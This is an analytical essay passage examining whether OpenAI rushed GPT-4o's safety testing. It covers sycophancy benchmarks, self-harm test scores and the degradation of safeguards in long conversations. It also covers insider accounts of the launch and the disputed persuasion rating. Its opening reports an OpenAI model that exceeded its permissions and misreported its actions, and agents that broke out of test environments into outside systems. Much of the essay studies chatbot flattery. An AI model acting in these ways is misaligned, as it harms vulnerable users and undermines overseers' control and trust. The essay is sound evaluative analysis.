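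Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in September OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could carry out complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model exceeded its permissions and sometimes misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch, and it kept that promise here. The decision also matches what Altman and Brockman wrote after Leike's resignation, that it was acceptable to delay a release for safety.

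This is limited evidence about the warning itself, because OpenAI's situation in September 2026 was unlike that of May 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* recounts that the company had by then admitted that its agents had broken out of test environments and into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance system. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Under that pressure, even a company with little interest in safety might have shelved the model. OpenAI is keeping the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and intends to correct the fault with reinforcement learning, so the fix depends on getting the reward signals right this time.

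## What tests and usage data show about GPT-4o

The figures showing that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own tests. Academic researchers have also compared models from several companies, which can help show whether GPT-4o was unusual. If it flattered people much more than its rivals did, that would be some evidence about OpenAI in particular. Similar behavior across companies would more likely have a cause the whole industry shares, such as training on users' preferences.

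### How GPT-4o compared with rival models

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mostly by checking whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as "1+1=3". That method misses requests for personal advice, where there is no right answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for such requests. It measures how far a reply protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image people try to keep up in front of others.

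The researchers gave eight models 3,027 real requests for advice and compared the replies with answers people had written. GPT-4o labeled whether each reply comforted the user without criticism, hedged, suggested ways to cope instead of changes, or accepted the premise of the question. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with more than 83% of them. On average, the models offered uncritical comfort in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for the human writers, and accepted the user's premise in 90%, compared with 60%.

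GPT-4o was among the worst models tested. Averaged over the four behaviours, it scored about the same as three Llama models from Meta and two models from the French company Mistral, all at 0.83 to 0.84. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.61.

The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took the top-voted comment on each post as the verdict. The models judged 2,000 posts where that comment blamed the poster and 2,000 where it cleared them, first with a one-word answer and then in a free-form reply.

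| Model | Cleared a poster Reddit blamed (one word) | Cleared a poster Reddit blamed (own words) | Blamed a poster Reddit cleared (one word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52% | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 45% | 46% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 18% | 26% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B (Meta) | 34% | 49% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 65% | 38% | 21% |
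| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | 56% | 34% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 37% | 40% | 44% |

GPT-4o has the third-highest rate of wrongly clearing people in the first column and the third-lowest in the second, so its rank depends on how the researchers asked the question. Gemini's low rate is less impressive because Gemini also blamed nearly half of the people Reddit had cleared. A model could get a rate of zero by blaming everyone, without giving good advice.

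Another test, SycEval, reverses the ranking. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the method: a model answers a question, the user objects, and a second model judges whether the answer has changed from right to wrong. Cheng and colleagues noted that SycEval had ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash the most sycophantic model and GPT-4o the least. Giving in to an objection and comforting someone who has behaved badly may be different faults. SycEval also has its own problems. An audit, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that models gave in more or less often depending on where the prompt placed a formatting instruction. The models it tested still gave in to objections of every strength, but the audit concluded that untested details like this can decide which model looks worse.

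*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by many of the same people, covered eleven models, including GPT-5. It found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The figure was 49% in the version that *Science* published in 2026, and The Decoder reported that even the least sycophantic model was far above the human rate.

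These results make sycophancy weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities. If careful and careless companies both produce models that flatter, we can learn little about a company from the fact that its model does. The ELEPHANT paper also found a plausible common cause. In three public datasets of the kind developers use for training, the replies people preferred contained more uncritical comfort and more hedging than those they rejected.

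Anthropic had its own test for sycophancy by 2022, yet Claude Sonnet 3.7 still found no fault with nearly half of the people Reddit users had blamed, although it did better than GPT-4o on most of the advice measures. Knowing about the problem and having a test for it was evidently not enough to remove it, which makes GPT-4o's flattery weaker evidence of neglect.

But Leike claimed that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, not that it was worse than its rivals. Several companies racing one another could all put products first. If they share the fault, that is evidence against OpenAI being unusually careless, but much weaker evidence that it was careful.

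Companies' models can also diverge in sycophancy over time. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared newer models on personal and workplace conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently ranked lowest for sycophancy, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. These differences suggest that a company's choices matter, but it would be unfair to hold OpenAI's 2024 model to a standard that developers reached two years later.

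### Which GPT-4o the researchers tested

Cheng and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024 in their eleven-model study, and they noted that it came before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Their comparison with rivals therefore leaves out the most flattering GPT-4o, which users had for only a few days, as well as the model launched in May 2024. It does show that a version released between the two was already flattering people months before OpenAI added the thumbs signal. This fits reports that OpenAI had relied heavily on user preferences for some time.

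The researchers also reached GPT-4o through its API, the programmers' interface, which leaves out the instructions and features that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models both ways on 1,000 of the Reddit posts. It also used 1,000 pairs of posts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, which can show whether a model agrees with whoever is asking. As the title indicates, scores differed between the two routes. The benchmark figures for GPT-4o are therefore only a rough guide to what ChatGPT's users saw.

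Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he wondered what those tests would have shown (sjadler, 2025, *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*). He also feared that preventing misbehaviour in AI might be much harder than the world can currently manage. This explanation differs from Leike's, and it is worth taking seriously because Adler has criticised the company. The disagreement between ELEPHANT and SycEval gives him some support, since OpenAI could have run a respectable test in early 2025 and found that GPT-4o was less sycophantic than Gemini.

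### What flattery does to the people who receive it

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had blamed the person telling the story, then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

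People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The gaps were larger for the imagined quarrels, at about two points for being in the right and one and a half for willingness to repair. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

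The last two figures are the most useful here because they confirm, independently of OpenAI, that judging models by user approval and return rates favours flattering ones. The researchers worked at universities and registered their plans in advance.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the harm claim, partly because being slower to apologise after a quarrel is far less serious than the injuries that families allege. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The measured effect is therefore the difference between a chatbot that always takes the user's side and one that never does, and some of it may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone, and measured intentions straight after a single conversation.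 *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Science, added a third experiment and raised the total to 2,405 people, with results in the same direction.

Research on delusions is closer to those injuries but less developed. Journalists and some clinicians use "AI psychosis" for cases in which people develop delusional, often grandiose, beliefs during long chatbot conversations. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis. It describes sycophancy as "believed to be responsible", which is a fair summary of the evidence.

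Researchers cannot ethically try to give people delusions, so they simulate the user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted 12-turn cases. In each case, a simulated user's beliefs, for example about a divine mission or a romance with the chatbot, become more extreme. The researchers score whether the model reinforces the beliefs, helps with harmful plans or steps in. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through the API, and GPT-5 in ChatGPT. One rater described a GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT as having "a complete absence of protective factors". Another wrote that GPT-5 seemed to understand very well that it was a machine.

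Some of the raters' remarks are less clear. One thought GPT-4o was willing to go along with the user but did not seem dangerous, and another noted that GPT-5 redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. These impressions suggest that GPT-5 was better, but they come from particular conversations with OpenAI's own models, so they don't show how GPT-4o compared with its rivals. Researchers were still publishing new tests for delusions, such as *DelusionEval* (2026), in August 2026. OpenAI had no standard test to use in May 2024, though it could have built one, as it later did.

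### The self-harm scores in the GPT-5 system card

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, cites two figures from the GPT-5 system card. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 100% in a category called "self-harm/instructions" on single prompts and 73.5% on conversations of several turns. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" by testing GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts, although people use ChatGPT in long conversations.

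Each score is the share of replies that a grading model did not judge to break OpenAI's policy, so the complaint is not quite right to call these figures success rates for "identifying" such content. GPT-4o's score of 73.5% means the grader judged about a quarter of its replies in the test to break the policy, which is a serious result for this category.

The drop does not show whether the extra turns lowered the score, or by how much, because the conversations were probably much harder as well. The lower score appears to come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of tests whose categories have the same names. In its October 2025 addendum to the card, OpenAI wrote that these tests were "deliberately intended to be challenging" and that it had built them around cases its existing models were handling badly. It added that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

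To separate the effect of request difficulty from that of conversation length, OpenAI would have to give the model the same hard requests both on their own and at the end of a long conversation. The complaint does not identify such a comparison or specify which version of GPT-4o OpenAI tested.

The scores are not precise to three digits. In the addendum, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 80.5% on self-harm instructions, seven points above GPT-4o's 73.5%, but OpenAI gave that same August version 85.8% in the system card for GPT-5.1. The August version's score for emotional reliance also rose from 50.7% to 68.8% between the two documents. On suicidal intent, the October version scored about six points higher than the August one in the addendum, but their scores were identical in the later card. OpenAI had warned that the newest tests might change and that results vary somewhat, so a gap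 of a few points between GPT-4o and its successor means little.

The 100% score is arguably more revealing than the 73.5%. A test that a model passes perfectly is too easy to find its weaknesses, so OpenAI now designs tests that its models cannot pass perfectly. If OpenAI tested self-harm only with single prompts before launching GPT-4o, it was poorly placed to learn how the model behaved with someone in a long crisis. That would be a gap in what OpenAI measured, like the missing sycophancy test, but only slight evidence for the schedule claim, because a company can choose an inadequate test without being in a hurry.

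The charge of concealment is even weaker. The lawyers found the result of the harder tests because OpenAI ran them and published the result beside the perfect score. They infer from the card what OpenAI did in 2024, and write only that the card "suggests" it.

### What OpenAI admitted about long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post that supports part of their argument. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that the classifiers meant to block dangerous content had sometimes underestimated how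 serious a message was.

Length is a problem even without degradation. Suppose that each reply to a person in crisis has a 99% chance of being acceptable, and that the chances are independent. The probability that every reply in a conversation is acceptable is then

0.99^10 ≈ 90% for 10 replies, and 0.99^100 ≈ 37% for 100 replies.

If the rate stays at 99%, a conversation with 100 such replies will more often than not contain at least one bad one. The odds are worse if the rate falls as the conversation goes on. These figures are only illustrative, because failures in real conversations are unlikely to be independent. One bad reply can set the tone for the next. Still, the figures show why a near-perfect score on single prompts would offer little reassurance about the safety of a teenager who, according to the complaint, sent more than 300 messages in one day.

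The admission is strong evidence that the weakness existed, because a company facing a lawsuit over a death has good reason to avoid making it. Whether it supports the override claim depends on when OpenAI found out. The phrase "We have learned over time" gives no date, and the complaint allows that OpenAI either found the weakness in testing and launched GPT-4o anyway, or learned of it in the months after launch. Only the first would mean that OpenAI set aside a known concern in order to launch. If the second is true, the question is how long OpenAI kept the model in use after it knew, which is also unclear from the post.

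OpenAI's later tests confirm that conversation length matters. In October 2025 it tested its models on long, difficult conversations in which a user asks for help with self-harm. It reported that the new version of GPT-5 was safer than the comparison model and that its safety declined less as the conversation went on. It also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in such conversations. According to the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added simulated long conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm to its tests before launching GPT-5.3 Instant. In 2026 it reported on safety summaries, notes that give the model context about risk when warning signs are spread over many messages. According to OpenAI, these notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%.

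OpenAI deserves credit for this work. It also means the company could build tests of this kind, so technical difficulty probably does not explain their apparent absence in 2024. A defender would answer, much as OpenAI did about sycophancy, that people were not yet confiding in chatbots on this scale.

### How many users showed signs of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. It gave three figures for users active in a given week, and with about 800 million weekly users, these amount to very large numbers of people.

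| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million |
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

*This share also includes messages with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

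OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, checked them with outside clinicians, and used them to detect such conversations in ordinary traffic. It called the results initial estimates that might change substantially. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

The conditions are rare, so even a good detector produces many false alarms, as OpenAI noted. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide, and that a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. That adds 999 false alarms, so OpenAI would report 0.18% of users, and fewer than half of them would be planning suicide. The detector can also miss people who plan suicide without mentioning it to ChatGPT, or whose wording it fails to flag. The true figure could be a good deal higher or lower than 0.15%.

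Even exact figures would not be evidence that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. Showing harm would require comparing users with similar people who do not use it, or comparing users before and after a change to the model. The estimates are also not specific to GPT-4o, because most users had moved to GPT-5 by October 2025.

If 1.2 million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, a change that helps or harms one in a thousand of them affects 1,200 people a week. A company with that many vulnerable users has a strong reason to test for rare failures. OpenAI's October post is evidence that it was testing for them by then, but it does not show when the company first had these figures or whether it could have estimated them in 2024.

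The same post contains OpenAI's most direct comparison of GPT-4o with its replacement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to messages that OpenAI had selected for their difficulty. They found fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, with reductions of 39% for severe mental health symptoms, 52% for suicide and self-harm, and 42% for emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but that disagreement is unlikely to explain reductions this large. A few weeks before the August post, OpenAI had also written that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" in instances it described as rare.

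GPT-4o was therefore worse at this than a model OpenAI built 17 months later. Most products are worse than their successors, so this is only modest evidence that OpenAI neglected safety at the time. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI could have made the same improvements before May 2024 with the methods it already had, but the figures don't show whether it could.

### Coincidence and conversation logs

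With so many users, some people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand even if it has no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. About a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT weekly. If users were as likely to die by suicide as everyone else, then

14,000 × 0.1 = 1,400

users would die by suicide every week through coincidence alone. Altman made the same estimate in an interview in September 2025, starting from 15,000 deaths a week and arriving at 1,500. He offered it as the number of people whom ChatGPT had probably talked to and failed to save.

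The estimate of 1,400 suicides a week among ChatGPT's users assumes that they resemble everyone else, which is crude. Suicide rates differ by age, sex and country, and users are not spread evenly across any of these. If their rate were half the world's average, the expected number would be 700 a week, and if it were 50% higher than average, 2,100. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 5%, it would add or prevent about 70 deaths a week. That would matter a great deal, but the expected number is too uncertain for anyone to detect such an effect by counting deaths.

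The fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying is almost no evidence that ChatGPT causes harm, because lawyers looking for such cases would find them whether the product was dangerous, harmless or helpful. The same goes for the number of lawsuits, which also depends on publicity and on how many law firms are looking for clients.

Conversation logs are much better evidence because they record what ChatGPT wrote. If it discouraged a person in crisis from telling their family, it failed by OpenAI's own rules, and coincidence cannot explain that. The logs are also dated, so a reader can check which version of the model was in use. For example, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 cannot have contributed to Adam Raine's death, because he died about two weeks before it was released.

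Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, reproduced counts that the Raines' lawyers say they drew from Adam's chats. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. If these counts are accurate, OpenAI's software detected the danger and the product did not act on it effectively. This is more useful as evidence about how OpenAI designed its safeguards than as evidence for the override claim, because an automatic flag that no employee reads is not a staff concern that a manager dismissed.

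The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That total does not distinguish encouragement from replies urging someone to call a suicide hotline, which also mention suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be counting some of the same replies. Only the full logs would settle how to interpret these counts, since each side has a reason to quote the passages that help its case.

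Even a complete chat log cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose as his condition worsened. The conversations may have made him worse, his decline may have led him to use ChatGPT more, or both. A log also leaves out most of a person's life, including illness, family, school and whatever they chose not to type.

Comparing many users would give much better evidence of whether GPT-4o caused harm than studying one person's chat log or death. OpenAI changed the model for hundreds of millions of people at known times, most abruptly in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o for free users within days. If GPT-4o was making vulnerable people worse, signs of crisis among people who had used it heavily should have declined after the switch, compared with paying customers who chose to go back to it. The comparison would still be imperfect, because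 the people who went back were probably more attached to GPT-4o to begin with. OpenAI holds the records that researchers would need.

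## What insiders said about the testing of GPT-4o before launch

Researchers' tests since May 2024 show that GPT-4o had faults, but they cannot show whether OpenAI missed them because it rushed. The best evidence on that comes from people who worked at the company that spring and later talked to reporters. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, so readers have to judge their accounts by what each person could have seen and how well the accounts fit together.

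### The last days before the launch

The Washington Post published the first detailed account in July 2024, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new set of tests because the company's leaders had already chosen a launch date in May. The testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing started. One of the three told the paper, "We basically failed at the process."

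The Post also interviewed a member of the preparedness team, which ran these tests. He spoke anonymously as the team's representative. He said that a week had been long enough to complete the tests and that top executives had fully supported the team, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said that OpenAI would allow more time in future.

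In late September the Wall Street Journal reported on the long hours safety staff worked before the launch and a later finding that the model might be too persuasive. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) summarised the Journal's story as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it needed more testing and was too risky. Within days Kahn, Goldman and Hays confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with multiple sources of their own and added detail in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (2024).

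One of those sources said teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. The safety teams "pleaded" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. The sources said this was because OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google, which was about to show new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, so it scheduled GPT-4o for 13 May.

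This is the best evidence for the schedule claim, but only one unnamed source described the refusal. The article also credits Murati with earlier delays, so launch dates did not always determine how much testing OpenAI did. OpenAI told the journalists that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with what Held had told the Post, because OpenAI would not need to promise testers more time if it launched only when they were ready.

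The party is weaker evidence than the refusal. The preparedness representative said he had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. So there would be a launch to celebrate either way, and even the unhappy employees expected the model to pass. The team also began rehearsing the tests a few weeks ahead and had human evaluators on standby in several cities.

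The fallback plan is evidence against the claim that OpenAI's leaders intended to ignore bad test results, since they would not have needed a plan if they did. But the plan could work only if bad results arrived in time. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing when it launched GPT-4o, and relied on a preliminary assessment that the model was safe. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

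None of the journalists reported that the Safety Advisory Group objected. A later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. There should therefore be a record of any launch against the group's advice. The group's written recommendation on GPT-4o, and its date, would be more useful than another anonymous interview.

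### What the week covered

The compressed tests came from the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that OpenAI adopted on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* lists the risks to track, provides a scorecard for the current level of each, and sets out who makes decisions. The rules address catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. GPT-4o was the company's first major opportunity to apply them.

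The results are in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI rated the model in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Each rating is low, medium, high or critical, and the worst one becomes the overall rating:

overall rating = max(cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion, autonomy) = max(low, low, medium, low) = medium

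If a model reaches the high threshold, OpenAI may not release it until its safeguards bring the rating down to medium.

Most of these tests had little to do with how people use a chatbot. For cybersecurity, testers gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of the high-school tasks and 1% of the professional ones. For biology, they randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a version that would not refuse. For autonomy, they gave the model tasks such as setting up another AI model on a rented server, and it completed none of them in 100 trials. The persuasion tests measured whether articles, chatbots and audio clips changed people's political views.

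None of this resembles months of conversation with a distressed teenager, but OpenAI had other staff for current products. When the framework appeared, The Decoder described three safety teams: Preparedness, Superalignment, and a Safety Systems team that dealt with current models. In a February 2025 account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) also described platform safety teams, which monitored models in use and passed what they learned to the other teams.

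The shortened testing time that the Post reported therefore mainly affected the people checking whether the model would help with weapons and hacking. It may have affected others too, since Kahn and colleagues wrote of "safety teams" in the plural without specifying which ones.

Whether a longer test period would have prevented the injuries that families allege depends on whether the tests could have found the fault at all. Suppose that each week of testing has a probability *q* of exposing a particular fault, independently of the other weeks. The probability of finding it in *n* weeks is then

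1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding a fault, ten weeks have about a 65% chance, so cutting ten weeks to one makes testers much more likely to miss it. If the weekly chance is zero because nobody is running the relevant kind of conversation, ten weeks are no better than one. The catastrophic-risk tests had about zero chance of finding faults in replies to a user in a long crisis. The claim about the shortened schedule could therefore be entirely true of those tests and still explain none of the deaths.

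Haste can also do harm indirectly, because testers working 20-hour days will probably stick to the list of tests. With more time, they might notice something odd and build a test for it. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the list as fixed.

### Outside testers and emotional reliance

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for longer than a week. According to its system card, more than 100 external red teamers worked on versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, until late June. The many subjects they were asked to examine included self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human. They began with single exchanges and later moved on to longer conversations. OpenAI also wrote that it ran catastrophic-risk tests throughout the model's development, with "a final sweep" before launch, which may have been the single week the Post reported.

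But most of this red teaming concerned speech. All the versions that OpenAI gave the red teamers could talk, and Held told the Post that the company withheld some multimedia features in May to continue its safety work on them. OpenAI did release the text chatbot, and wrote in a footnote that it had found no ordinary risks in it beyond those it had already described for GPT-4. METR and Apollo Research, two outside groups that test models for dangerous capabilities, assessed GPT-4o only after the text version was released.

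OpenAI published the card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch and a few weeks after the Post's story. It is the company's own description of a process its staff had just criticised in public, and it does not date the individual tests. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies follow their internal policies, and his point applies here.

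OpenAI wrote in the card that during early testing it had seen people use language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It considered these cases benign but thought they showed a need to study how such effects develop over longer periods. It added that a model that completes tasks for users and remembers details about them could lead to "over-reliance and dependence".

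The system card shows that OpenAI had thought about emotional reliance by August 2024, and perhaps before the launch, since the early testing it mentions included red teaming and trials by OpenAI's own staff. This gives little support to the override claim, because the concern was general and OpenAI did not describe anyone asking for a delay because of it. OpenAI promised further study and did some, including research with MIT published in March 2025. It did not publish a test for emotional reliance until October 2025, fourteen months after the card.

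Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers kept using data about which replies users preferred to train updates to GPT-4o. According to Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli reproduces, some staff had earlier warned against relying too heavily on that data. If that is right, it is closer to a disregarded warning than anything in the reports about the test week. But it concerns later updates rather than the launch, and the Journal did not name its sources.

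The card also contains a self-harm score. The text version of GPT-4o then in use scored a perfect 1.0 for not giving self-harm instructions, as did the newer text and voice versions. The perfect score that the Raines' lawyers later found in the GPT-5 system card was therefore already a year old. Another month with the same test would have produced the same score. A harder test was missing, and the reports about the launch do not show whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for one. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, a group that does not include a teenager asking for comfort.

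### The persuasion rating

The most serious specific allegation about the launch is that GPT-4o may have failed one of OpenAI's own tests. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, some time after the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told others at the company that the risk might be "high" rather than "medium". Under the framework, a high rating would have kept GPT-4o off the market until OpenAI reduced the risk.

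OpenAI denied this. It said that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method and that its medium rating was correct. It also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely, but this argument is weak because the company was not yet looking for signs of distress in its users' conversations.

The details in the system card make either account believable. In the text tests, political articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o were compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, so the Safety Advisory Group recommended a "borderline medium" rating. In voice tests with more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones and its conversations had 65%, so OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. A rating that depends on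 a few comparisons out of twelve could easily change under a different analysis, and a flawed second analysis could just as easily inflate it.

The source seems to have been repeating what the researcher told colleagues, so the account is at least secondhand. Nobody is reported to have known of the researcher's finding before 13 May. If the researcher was right, the allegation would show what rushed testing can miss, which supports the schedule claim, but not that anyone ignored a known result in order to launch.

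OpenAI's actions after the researcher spoke up are a better test of its priorities. The August system card gives the medium rating and does not discuss a higher one. If OpenAI had already found the flaw by then, publishing the disputed result with an explanation would have taken little effort and let outsiders check the explanation. But a company confident in its rating might still leave out an analysis it considered wrong, as most people do when they write up an experiment.

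### Who spoke, and what they could have seen

Several of OpenAI's best-known critics were not in a position to watch the GPT-4o tests, because they had already left.

| Speaker | Position in early May 2024 | First-hand knowledge of the GPT-4o tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed sources of the Washington Post | "Familiar with the matter" | Likely for the one who said "we", unclear for the others |
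| Unnamed preparedness representative | Helped plan and run the tests | Yes |
| Unnamed sources of Kahn and colleagues | Familiar with the launch | Probable, for at least one |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Possible, but his thread does not mention the tests |
| Steven Adler | Still at OpenAI | Possible, but his remarks quoted above concern sycophancy and the industry |
| William Saunders | Left in February | No |
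| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left in April | No |

The Post also quoted Saunders, who complained on a podcast that OpenAI's safety work had repeatedly been "rushed and not very solid" because staff had to meet a product's shipping date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* also reported his comparison of the company to the Titanic. That comparison is an opinion. His remark about shipping dates is evidence about launches before GPT-4o, not GPT-4o itself, and it suggests that the trouble in May was not a one-off.

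Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized", that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risk, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what researchers could publish. He acknowledged that he had not had access to what went on behind the scenes after Altman's return. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders were less interested in hearing about risk, which fits Leike's remark about culture, but his account is not evidence about how long anyone tested GPT-4o.

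The remaining witnesses are anonymous, and it is hard to know how many there are because reporters usually can't find out who talked to a rival newspaper. The Post had three critics and, it seems, the preparedness representative. Kahn and colleagues quoted at least two people on the launch and wrote that multiple sources had confirmed parts of the Journal's account. The three stories could rest on as few as four people if every later source had already talked to the Post. If none had, there are probably at least six, plus however many the Journal interviewed.

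The two figures, one week and nine days, are close enough to describe the same event but different enough to suggest that the second was not copied from the first, which is mildly reassuring. The preparedness representative's account also matters for more than the figure he gave, because he agreed with the critics that the launch date had squeezed the testing even though he had a reason to protect his team and his employer. He and the critics still disagree about whether this made the results worse.

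Some of the anonymous sources may be people who left in protest. Kahn and colleagues interviewed current and former employees, who feared breaking the nondisclosure terms in their contracts. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o list Leike, Sutskever, Schulman and Brundage under "additional leadership" and, under safety and preparedness, at least two more of the people Goldman counted among the departures. The credits don't identify any of the sources, but the people who launched GPT-4o and the people who left that year overlapped a good deal, so the resignations and the anonymous interviews should not count as fully separate evidence.

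The timing of the stories also suggests that their sources leaned toward critics. The Post published two months after Leike's thread. The Journal and Fortune published within a week of the announcement that Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, were leaving. Reporters were looking for stories of conflict and probably made fewer calls to people who thought the testing had gone well, while people who had lost arguments inside the company had reason to talk.

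### Staff, money and computing power

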